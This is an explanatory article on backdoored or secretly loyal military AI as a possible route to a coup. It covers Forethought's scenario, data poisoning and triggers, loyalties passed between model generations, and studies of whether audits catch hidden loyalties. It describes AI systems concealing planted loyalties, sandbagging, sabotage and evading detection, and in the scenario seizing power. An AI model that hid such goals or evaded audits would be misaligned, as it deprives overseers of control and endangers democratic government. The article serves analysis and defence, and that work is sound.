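# Backdoored military AI as a route to a coup

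## What a hidden loyalty in a military AI is

A backdoored military AI is a weapon, robot or planning system with hidden behaviour deliberately built in to serve someone other than the armed force using it. The fear is that enough of these systems in one army would let a few people, or even one, carry out a coup, which is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group using force or the threat of it. Nobody has staged a coup this way, so the concern rests on an argument about where military automation leads. The fullest version of that argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy.

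In one of its fictional scenarios, set in 2030, the US government pools its most advanced AI development in a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives the director, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once Reeves has a system that can improve itself, he gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons, and an AI adviser that only he can consult proposes making every future system secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce does so, each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and no outside body has the expertise to find it. The army then receives drones, tanks and communication networks with this loyalty built in. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves surrounds the White House with combat robots that the generals cannot override,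 and declares himself head of state.

The story combines the three things that Forethought thinks would make advanced AI dangerous in this way. Reeves's research staff show singular loyalty, the open obedience of AI systems to one leader or a few. The drones and tanks have a secret loyalty. The adviser gives Reeves exclusive access to abilities nobody else can match. The story also assumes that an army has bought a great many autonomous military systems, meaning weapons, robots or drones that can do a soldier's work without a human operator.

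### How coups work without AI

A plotter needs some soldiers to obey him and the rest, usually most of the army, to stand aside. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why they do. Soldiers don't want to fight their own countrymen, and they want to end up on the winning side, so what each unit does depends on what it expects the others to do. Plotters try to shape those expectations. They may capture the radio station and announce, in terms modest enough to be believed, that the senior generals support them. They may occupy a few important buildings. Or they may call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has already agreed, knowing that nobody will dare to object first. An army that mostly prefers the old government can end up serving the new one because its members cannot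 safely find out that they are the majority.

Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that a few battalions have sufficed where they could keep other forces from intervening. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which Forethought lists among its references, presents a dataset for the same years. It defines a coup as an open, unconstitutional attempt by soldiers or other powerful people inside the state apparatus to remove a serving head of state, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. That definition excludes a president who uses troops to stay in office illegally, because no head of state is removed, and the head of a private AI company, who is not part of the state apparatus. The history is therefore good evidence of how little force a coup can need, but much weaker evidence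 of how often an AI executive would succeed at one.

Military coups are rare in established democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. After South Korea's President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, special forces went to the National Assembly, reportedly to stop it from revoking the decree. The Diplomat (2025) says disobedience by lower-ranking soldiers played a crucial part in the operation's failure. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* reports that soldiers and police mostly carried out illegal orders half-heartedly and some actively resisted, while lawmakers got into the building and voted and citizens protested outside. The soldiers' reluctance was therefore one cause among several, and much of it fell well short of mutiny. Half-hearted compliance can still give lawmakers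 enough time to vote, but a military robot would not hold back in this way unless someone designed it to.

Davidson argues that a tenth of a military's automated forces would be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other nine tenths defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

### Backdoors, triggers and loyalties

A backdoor is hidden behaviour deliberately built into a system, which appears only under conditions known to whoever put it there. The word, signal or situation that sets it off is the trigger. In ordinary software, a backdoor is a piece of code that somebody can in principle find and read. An AI model learns its behaviour from data, so an attacker can create a backdoor through data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that this leaves no altered line of code for a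 security tool to flag. They give the example of an autonomous weapon with a backdoor that makes it hold fire against anything displaying certain visual markers. In a war, this would protect enemy vehicles that carried the markers, and in a coup it would stop the army's own weapons from firing on the plotters' forces.

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately trained into an AI, to advance the interests of a particular actor. This actor, called the principal, may be a person, a company or a state. According to Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), an attacker who plants a loyalty specifies a goal, such as "advance X's interests", and leaves the model to work out what would serve it, whereas an attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor specifies a behaviour. A loyalty demands far more of the model, which has to represent who X is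 and what X wants, recognise an opportunity, and judge whether acting on it would risk detection.

Usage varies, though. Banerjee and Aarne contrast basic backdoors with "sophisticated secret loyalties" that need no specific trigger. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly and sort loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to the model's own continuous assessment of every situation. Action space breadth runs from a single act fixed in advance to whatever the model judges would help its principal. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises both dimensions.

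An example at the narrow end of both dimensions is a drone that flies ordinary missions until it receives a password, and then attacks a target that the attacker chose during training. An example at the broad end of both is a planning system that advises a general staff and treats every question as a possible chance to help its principal. It usually gives honest advice, because that is the best way to avoid suspicion. Occasionally it slants an estimate, or recommends that a dependable brigade go on exercise far from the capital. Davidson (2026), in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, calls this second kind a non-password loyalty, since the model pursues the hidden goal all the time.

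Reeves's combat robots activate only when they receive an order, but they need judgement to surround the White House and deal with any resistance. The AI systems that design the robots have to be loyal all the time, or they would not pass the loyalty on to the next generation.

A sabotaged drone could arguably have no loyalty at all if the password made it obey whoever was giving it instructions. *Secretly Loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2025) reasonably excludes such a model from its definition, since nothing in the model favours one person over another. But if only the plotters know the password, they can still use these drones as their army. A military that screened its purchases only for secret loyalties in Banerjee's sense would miss them.

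### What a secret loyalty is not

Military AI could also serve a coup openly. Forethought imagines a country buying robot soldiers in a hurry, amid tension with a rival. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first, so in some circumstances they carry out illegal orders. This is singular loyalty, and it could also lead to a coup, but someone can read the model spec (the developer's document stating how its models should behave), notice the gap and object before delivery. Kwon and colleagues accept that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties. They call for technical research on secret ones because secrecy is meant to defeat that kind of scrutiny.

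Hacking is also a separate route. An attacker who hacks deployed weapons takes over machines that were sound when the army received them, and needs a way in on the day of the coup. A secret loyalty is already in the AI when the army receives it, so securing the military's network doesn't protect against it. The two routes can overlap, because a foreign power might hack an AI project (a company or government programme that develops the most capable AI models) to plant a loyalty there. The break-in would then happen years before the coup, on the AI project's systems rather than the military's.

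Refusing an order does not by itself make an AI disloyal. Suppliers set limits in contracts and model specs, and Forethought wants them to, starting with a rule that AI systems follow the law. A military customer who dislikes a published limit can negotiate or buy elsewhere, and the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic openly disputed limits of this sort. It would be different if the supplier concealed part of a rule, such as an exception for orders from its own chief executive.

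Secret loyalties can also be confused with goals that arise by accident in training, the usual subject of worries about misaligned AI. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* distinguishes where a hidden goal came from and what the goal is. An employee might tamper with training data to make a model loyal to himself. An extremist might use the same method to insert an ideology, which is deliberate but involves no principal. A badly designed reward might accidentally make a model loyal to the company's chief executive or give it a drive for self-preservation. Only the employee's tampering produces a secret loyalty as defined here. The distinction matters in practice because a planted loyalty serves a person who can leave traces in the logs and can fear prison. That person can also support the plot with money, official position and contacts, which a model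 with an accidental goal would have to acquire by itself.

### Two hard cases

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released a new version of its chatbot, Grok 4, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views on contentious subjects. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Grok* (2025) that he asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched the social network X for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". The behaviour was erratic. Another user reported that the same question led the model to search for Grok's own past statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked instead whom "one" should support, he got a long reply with a comparison table.

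The standing instructions that Willison extracted from the model did not mention Musk. He guessed that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so, when asked for its opinion, reasoned its way to Musk's. xAI gave much the same explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), and added an instruction that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI had already told the model, in an earlier revision of the instructions, that this was not "the desired policy" and that a fix to the model itself was on the way.

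Whether this was a secret loyalty depends on which definition one uses. Kwon and colleagues cite what is evidently the same episode, describing a deployed model that would "systematically" consult one individual's views, though "systematically" is rather strong for such erratic behavior. The definition in their abstract covers any model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. It doesn't require intent, so Grok 4 comes fairly close to meeting it. Forethought's summary of the same paper adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally, which rules Grok 4 out if xAI's account is right.

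The stricter wording suits the subject better, since a coup needs a plotter. Grok 4 is also a doubtful example because repeating Musk's opinions is not quite the same as advancing his interests, and very little was hidden. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes the model's visible reasoning as noting that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". The episode does show that a leaning towards one powerful person can appear in a widely used product without anyone choosing to put it there. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* treats such accidents as less dangerous than planted loyalties, because they do not come with a power-seeking executive. If they became common, however, a developer caught with a planted loyalty could more plausibly claim that it was accidental.

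The other hard case concerns the word "secret" when the principal is the chief executive of the company that built the model. Kwon and colleagues say the loyalty is hidden from operators, auditors and users. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, says that it must be hidden from "other legitimate actors, including the AI developer". Taken literally, this seems to exclude a loyalty ordered by the chief executive, who is part of the developer, yet Banerjee names company leaders among the likeliest culprits. Presumably "the developer" here means the rest of the organisation, such as the board, the engineers and the security staff, who might blow the whistle. That reading does not obviously cover a company whose entire leadership is involved in the plan. Kwon and colleagues' wording does, since the army operating the weapons still does not know about the loyalty.

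Their list of operators, auditors and users also has a gap, because it leaves out legislatures and courts. Suppose a defence minister and a supplier agree, in a classified annex, that a fleet of drones will take orders from the minister alone. The officers who run the drones and the cleared auditors know about the agreement, but parliament and the courts do not. The loyalty is hidden from no one on the list, yet Banerjee's "other legitimate actors" plainly include a legislature. For a weapon, the sensible test is whether the people with legal power to stop its deployment know whom it will obey.

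## The argument that it could deliver a coup

Companies have brought about coups before. Davidson's example, in his AXRP interview, is the American fruit company of the original "banana republic", which arranged for a country's military to do the work. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had seized power with its own weapons, and suggested two reasons. The weapons needed soldiers to use them, and soldiers are committed to the rule of law. Governments also buy from several manufacturers, so a plot would need rival firms to collude. Forethought thinks AI could remove both obstacles. Its argument for the secret-loyalty route comes down to five premises:

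1. Armed forces will field enough autonomous military systems to matter.
2. Someone at the top of an AI project could have a loyalty planted unnoticed, once AI systems do the research.
3. Each generation of models will pass the loyalty to the next, and eventually into military systems.
4. The military's checks will miss it.
5. The compromised part of the force will be enough to take power.

### Enough machines

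In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. Part of its purpose is to overcome the obstacles that have kept the Pentagon from adopting cheap drones in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The command needs authorisation from Congress, although the officials in charge wrote that the defence secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress passed no legislation.

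A coup of the kind Forethought describes needs forces that can do things like hold a ministry and guard prisoners, which drones that find and hit their own targets cannot do, even in large numbers. The premise that military AI could carry out such a coup is therefore still a forecast in late 2026. The obvious objection to it is that armies are cautious and their rules keep people in charge.

The main American rules for developing and using autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It includes guidelines meant to make failures rarer and less harmful. It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A bill that a Senate panel approved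 in mid-2026 would define it by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update the directive, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the memorandum also puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time since 2012, with a review every year.

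These rules may restrain a plotter less than they seem to. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field. Doctrine governs how operators use these weapons, but it would not stop backdoored software from carrying out a plotter's order. A plotter might therefore have more machines to use than are officially counted as autonomous. A manual override would help only if it worked independently of the compromised software.

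Forethought argues that competition could override this caution. It expects millions of AI researchers, each more capable than a human, to speed up weapons development so much that a country which held back would fear defeat. Officials could then easily dismiss a warning about coups as speculative. A treaty might relieve the pressure, but *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in November that both countries looked set to oppose even opening negotiations on binding rules.

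### Planting the loyalty

In April 2025 Forethought conceded that this step would be very difficult with the technology available then. Developers could already train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took extensive technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Forethought expects automated AI research to change this. A chief executive with sole control of AI systems that can do such research could have them do all the work, and the company would have few human developers left to notice.

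Davidson described to AXRP several ways such a plot could be discovered. Training data leaves records, and employees may run tests that the plotter didn't foresee. Even if the backdoor goes unnoticed at first, somebody could expose it five years later by running a better test on a stored copy of the model. Davidson suspects that for most of the period of rapid AI progress, a chief executive considering the plan would conclude that he might get caught. A president who wants robots to obey him doesn't run this risk, because he can argue for it openly.

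Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. The AI must be loyal in the way the principal intended, able to hide that loyalty from its developers and other overseers, and both capable enough and deployed in the right places to achieve something important for the principal. Banerjee thinks the first condition already holds or nearly does, and expects the third to hold once AI can automate AI research. The second condition, concealment, is the least certain. A human spy can think in private, but a developer can monitor an AI's written reasoning and deny it any unmonitored channel. Banerjee expects this monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

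The first condition could still fail if training taught the model something broader than the attacker wanted. Banerjee imagines an attempt to make a model favour Pyongyang's view when discussing the Korean peninsula but behave normally otherwise. The model might learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which would expose the tampering. Something similar happened by accident in the experiment that gave "emergent misalignment" its name. Researchers trained models on insecure computer code, and the models went on to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans by AI. Banerjee nevertheless sees little evidence that this problem will stop attackers, because in two experiments models with planted loyalties behaved as intended and the loyalties did not spread. The research systems in Forethought's chain would be a harder test, since a loyalty that is always active has many more chances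 to be noticed.

The plot also has a human weak point, because somebody has to tell the AI systems doing the research what to do, in nearly ordinary language and in enough detail for them to act on it. Banerjee argues that defenders could therefore concentrate on what people write to the machines, which is much easier to follow than what very capable machines write to each other. This works against a chief executive only if the logs go to someone he cannot overrule.

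### From one generation to the next

As in the Reeves story, the plotter's AI systems have to pass their loyalty down through successive models until some of those models are designing weapons or the software that controls weapons. Banerjee expects a loyal model to behave well for a long time meanwhile, because passing the loyalty to its successors is the most useful thing it can do for its principal.

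However, later training might erase the loyalty. Banerjee gives the example of an attacker who interferes in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The loyalty then has to survive three more months of legitimate training. Companies also keep adjusting their models after release, which could erase it too. So the attacker has to instil the loyalty and also make the model resist losing it, which is a second technical problem.

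This objection is strong against a lone employee. It is weaker against a chief executive whose loyal AI systems already run the training, because those systems could check whether the loyalty had survived and restore it if it had not. But a military contractor may retrain the model with its own staff and data after the developer hands it over, which makes the objection somewhat stronger again.

Davidson raised a harder problem on the AXRP podcast. He expects that a general-purpose model would help design hundreds of specialised AI systems rather than steer every drone and robot itself. These systems would control hundreds of kinds of equipment and interact in complicated ways, and the plotter would need ultimate control over all of them. Human engineers or less powerful AI systems at the contractors might review the designs and notice something wrong. Davidson said that gaining this control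 might not be feasible.

Forethought's discussion of hacking provides part of a reply. If AI systems from a single project design most of an army's weapons in a hurry, they may reuse the same software, leaving a plotter fewer designs to corrupt. But that passage concerns accidental vulnerabilities, and a common bug is much easier to spread across hundreds of systems than a working loyalty. This premise has the least support of the five.

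### Getting past the military's checks

Armies test what they buy, but Forethought worries that the decisive tampering may have happened long before the military started buying. If an AI project's internal systems were already loyal to its chief executive, they could work hard to ensure that the finished product passed the military's tests. The project might also be so far ahead, like Reeves's, that nobody else could vet its work.

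American policy addresses this mainly at the point of delivery. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on. Officials must also draw up standard testing methods and bring in models from several vendors. The rule on modification would stop a supplier from secretly adding a loyalty in a later update, but it would not catch one already in the product, because the supplier would not need to change anything.

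One provision does apply at an earlier stage, requiring agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include help with vetting personnel, joint exercises that simulate attacks, and better security for data centres. Such measures could stop a foreign agent or a corrupt engineer, but they would be much less useful against a chief executive, who has a large say in whether the company takes part.

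The case against this premise is that detection methods will improve too, as Forethought accepts, and that the military may be looking for backdoors. Davidson said on AXRP that the military already worries about Chinese attempts to seize control of its systems and might well look for tampering that began inside an AI company. Much also depends on how far ahead the leading project is. Companies of similar strength could check each other's models, and a plotter would have to corrupt several of them. But Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead.

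### Whether a tenth of the force is enough

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the objection with Davidson that two thirds of an army ought to beat the other third. Davidson agreed, provided that the two thirds know they are all on the same side. In Singh's account, plotters succeed by keeping the majority from knowing this.

For example, suppose an officer who resists a coup loses three times as much if it succeeds as he gains if it fails. He will resist only if he thinks the chance of failure is above 75%. When the radio announces that the generals support the coup and no general denies it, nearly every officer's estimate can fall below 75% at once, even if all of them detest the plotters.

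The loyal tenth of an automated force would make no such calculation. It would act whatever the others did, giving the plotter a more dependable core than human conspirators. But the other nine tenths might be just as dependable. If their instructions were to defend the constitutional government, or simply to keep obeying their usual commanders, a radio announcement would not stop them. Davidson assumes that they would default to inaction, but whoever writes their rules decides that. The rule-writers could easily make the mistake of choosing inaction, because a machine that stays put when the legal position is unclear sounds safe.

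Singh's theory still applies to any remaining human units, where it suggests reasons a coup could be either harder or easier. An AI executive has no standing in the army, so his claim to have the generals behind him would be harder to believe than a general's. Soldiers who saw a company's robots outside parliament might also agree quite quickly on who the enemy was. But no unit could be certain that its own drones had no backdoor, and a plotter who controlled a tenth of the machines could plausibly claim to control all of them. The historical cases cannot show which effect would be stronger, since the forces in them were human.

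Loyal planning software might matter more than loyal weapons. Forethought suggests that if officers came to rely on one AI system for strategic advice, whoever controlled it could have every copy advise them at the same moment to support the coup. This would coordinate support for the coup, as seizing a radio station does, and would require far less automation than a robot army. The plotters would still need some troops to begin the coup.

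Plotters also have to hold power after seizing it. Davidson mentioned on AXRP a military coup in Ghana that caused such widespread dissatisfaction that power eventually returned to a more democratic government. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation a new regime would otherwise need. This would require automating the civil service and much of the economy as well as the army, so a coup that initially succeeded might still fail within a year.

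### What the premises add up to

The conclusion depends heavily on how likely each premise is. If each has a 50% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 80% each, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who gives four premises 80% but gives only 20% to the claim that a loyalty could spread through hundreds of military systems should arrive at about 8%, much closer to the sceptics.

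Conditioning each estimate on the earlier premises matters because the premises tend to be true or false together. A single dominant AI project would make it easier to plant a loyalty, pass it on and get it past the military. Multiplying separate estimates will therefore probably give too low a figure. The calculation also leaves out motive, and including it would lower the figure, because some executive has to want to attempt a coup.

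Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% when Filan asked him on AXRP, but he called the figure "very made up" and gave no time period. He thought it fairly likely that a very small number of companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some extra influence. He was less sure that an executive would do something as egregious as planting a secret loyalty, or that the scheme would work technically. He reasoned that two uncertain steps at about 40% each put the answer in roughly the right range, then wondered whether it should be higher, since a coup could come from a company or from the government.

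The 10% therefore covers much more than backdoored weapons, including coups by a president whose military robots are openly loyal to him. An estimate for backdoored weapons alone would have to be lower, and none was given.

### Timing, and the danger to the plotter

Banerjee doubts that the danger will start with robots. In Banerjee's view, a secretly loyal AI could do catastrophic harm once it had any one of three abilities: automating AI research, persuading people better than any human can, or controlling robots and other physical systems. Banerjee expects automated research to come first, considers superhuman persuasion speculative, and sees robotic force as a real prospect that may take a long time. This order fits Forethought's chain, in which the loyalty starts in the research systems. But it means that an army that waits for robot soldiers before checking for hidden loyalties could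 be buying from a company where the loyalty has already passed through several generations of AI systems. A principal with that much hidden control over the leading AI project might also find an easier way to power than a military coup.

On AXRP, Filan suggested that plotters might be deterred by the risk that an AI able to hide its loyalty to the chief executive from everyone else is also hiding other goals from the chief executive. He argued that the heads of AI companies already live comfortably, so even a 5% chance of handing the world to a hostile AI ought to put them off. Davidson was not convinced, because he thought a company could have good evidence that its model had no goals of its own, including from tests far more sophisticated than any outside auditor's. He also expects planted loyalties to become feasible before models can deceive their makers unaided, because many AI systems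 working on the problem together can achieve much more than one model improvising.

Filan answered that a coup also requires the company to push its AI into the military faster than it otherwise would, which makes any mistake more damaging. Davidson accepted this as a source of hope, but only to the extent that companies worry about misalignment, and he expects them to deploy their systems widely anyway. Banerjee's point about later training implies another difficulty for the plotter, because if a model resists attempts to remove its loyalty, its principal may also be unable to correct that loyalty when it comes out slightly wrong.

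All this might deter a careful executive, but an overconfident one could still go ahead. Forethought thinks a coup using AI systems that only appeared loyal might well succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

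## Whether a planted loyalty can be found

If an army distrusts a new AI system, retraining it without first looking for a hidden loyalty is a poor substitute for an alignment audit, which investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with safety training, but the backdoors survived. Adversarial training, which provokes a model into behaving badly and then corrects it, could hide a backdoor without removing it.

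How much auditors find depends a good deal on their access to the model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that they had secretly trained to exploit flaws in its own grading. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team failed in a black-box audit, in which it could only talk to the model. An army is also limited to a black-box audit if its supplier withholds the internals and training data.

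### Asking the model

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the coup scenario. Lamerton and Roger trained three small open models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician when a user already held extreme views favouring that politician. They trained the models to behave as ordinary assistants otherwise.

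In new conversations of the kind meant to trigger it, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three model sizes. It rarely appeared in other conversations. It appeared in at most one conversation in 40 when the user's views did not meet the condition, and in at most one in 100 when a different politician stood to benefit.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge, using five techniques at each level. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, wrote the first words of its answer for it to continue, and did the same with what looked like its private notes. They also had it continue a text without the chat format, and let it write the user's lines as well as its own. Each technique produced 30 responses per model at each level.

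| What the auditors knew | Best result for one technique on one model | All five techniques together, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not what activates the loyalty | 17% | 3–6% |
| Both | 33% | 5–17% |

The last row hardly counts as an audit, since the auditors are asking the model to confirm what they already know. Comparing the third and fourth rows is more useful, because it shows that knowing whom the loyalty served helped the auditors a little, while knowing when it would activate didn't help at all. A defence ministry can list suspicious names more easily than it can list every situation in which a model might misbehave.

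Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model and scores the model's behaviour. It did no better at the first three levels. When it had the full description, people reading its transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models. But they also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before any loyalty training. A small model under pressure will apparently encourage many things, so such results mean little without comparison to a model that hasn't had the loyalty training.

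### What no detections in 30 tries shows

Suppose a technique has a probability *p* of exposing the loyalty each time an auditor uses it. The chance that it fails 30 times in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. If *p* is 9.5%, the technique still has about a 5% chance (0.905³⁰) of producing a zero in the table. Lamerton and Roger calculate the range for *p* slightly differently and get 0% to 11%. Pooling the five techniques gives no detections in 150 responses, which lowers the upper limit to about 2%.

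Even these limits are somewhat optimistic, because the auditors got the 30 responses by asking ten questions three times each. If the three answers to each question were always alike, the experiment would effectively have only ten tries, and a true rate of 26% could just as easily produce a zero.

The scoring, by contrast, understates how much an investigator could learn. A response counted as a confession only if it named the right politician, condition and behaviour. A model that gave only the politician's name would have scored zero, though the name would have been very useful to a real investigator.

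A low rate per question may not prevent detection, because auditors can ask many questions. A loyalty that showed in 2% of responses would almost certainly show at least once in a thousand. But auditors would also have to recognise it, and models questioned this way often produce false confessions that match what the questioner seems to be looking for. Across the whole experiment, an AI judge flagged 106 responses as genuine, but the researchers confirmed only 71 when they read them. They could tell which were genuine because they had planted the loyalty themselves. An army's auditors couldn't check confessions this way, because they wouldn't know what loyalty, if any, had been planted.

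### Screening the training data

Looking at the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones at three levels of dilution, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and had another AI model rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3% it was one of three. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the intended cases after dilution.

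Much of the fall in the hit rate from 71% to 33% reflects the smaller share of poisoned conversations. At the lowest level, only 3% of conversations were poisoned, so a 33% hit rate was still about ten times better than picking at random. The screen also missed many poisoned conversations. A sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain 12 or 13, but only five got the worst rating. All these rates are rough because so few conversations were flagged. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, which seems right if the developer takes each flag seriously.

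A bigger worry is that their poisoned data was blatant, with users who wanted violence and an assistant that encouraged them. Data that taught a planning system to bias its estimates in a general's favour would contain nothing so obvious. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, found that harmful training data can pass a safety screen similar to those the company uses.

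Screening also requires an honest screener with access to the data. In the coup scenario, the plotter's AI systems may prepare the data and run the screen, so an outside auditor would need training records that the developer could not alter afterwards.

### Looking inside

Soon after *Sleeper Agents*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple probes, which are small statistical tests on a model's internal activity, could detect when one of the backdoored models was about to misbehave. Lamerton and Roger did not try such methods, but they think these may succeed where their own questions failed. They add that nobody knows whether the probes would work on models trained to resist detection.

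Sheshadri and colleagues give some reason for caution about detection. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses at what was wrong with it. When the investigator used only ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right 36% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools for reading the models' internals helped on the easier models but did slightly worse than ordinary conversation on models given tougher training against confessing.

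This does not quite contradict the success of Marks's teams, which were human and had the training data. The investigator was a small AI model that often found a useful clue but failed to follow it up. Human review still seems to matter. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and hid them among two harmless ones. A researcher reading an automated auditor's transcripts identified all three within two hours. The auditor's own summaries and scores exposed only one, because averaging over about 2,100 transcripts obscured the damning conversations.

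That test is relevant to the first step in Forethought's scenario, where AI research systems secretly work against the company that runs them. But nobody had trained the models in the test to hide their sabotage, and some of them wrote out their intentions plainly.

None of these contests gives a reliable estimate of how often an audit would succeed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, explains why. The study had ten models and one team of auditors, who could not repeat a blind test once they knew the answers. Several techniques looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming deliberately.

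### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) also gives a mathematical reason to doubt black-box audits. It proves that a malicious trainer can take any model of a standard kind and add a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal. The backdoor responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An auditor without the key could find a working trigger only by forging a signature, so the backdoor stays hidden from such audits as long as the signature scheme is secure.

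Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can also escape auditors who can inspect the whole model, but only for a restricted family of fairly simple learning methods. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) addresses the general case but assumes that honest trainers also scramble their models to make them unreadable. An army could refuse to buy a scrambled model.

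Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes another limit on hiding backdoors. Suppose the attacker works only by labelling training examples according to a secret rule about what counts as a trigger. If training installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with full access and equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, training can't install the backdoor. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

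Kaneko's result offers an army limited reassurance because the defender already has examples of the trigger. It concerns working out the trigger's rule, which is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. Before a coup, an army may have no examples, and the first might be the order to move on the capital. A chief executive who controls the model's internals could also plant a loyalty by means other than labelling data.

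However, the theorem applies most naturally to backdoors triggered by passwords. A planning system that looks for chances to help its principal has no secret key, because it responds to ordinary events that an auditor could imitate. An auditor could in principle expose such a loyalty by simulating a constitutional crisis, unless the model detected the simulation.

### The defenders' advantages

Banerjee argues that planted loyalties should be easier to defend against than goals that arise by accident, because an attacker deliberately creates them.

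If an attacker has a procedure for planting loyalties, a defender with equal skill and computing power can run it too, study the traces it leaves, and look for those traces in other systems. The attacker also has to check that the loyalty was planted, so some test for it must exist. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, meaning only that someone might find such a test.

Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest that the rehearsal has to match the real attack quite closely. Their best tool exposed 87% of hidden behaviours in the models with the easiest kind of training. Against the hardest kind, no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. A defender who rehearsed on the first kind would be badly overconfident about the second. And if the attacker ran the leading AI project, the defender would not have equal skill and computing power.

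Monitoring what people tell the AI systems that do the research avoids these difficulties, because it doesn't require judging the finished model. However, a chief executive may control the logs of those exchanges.

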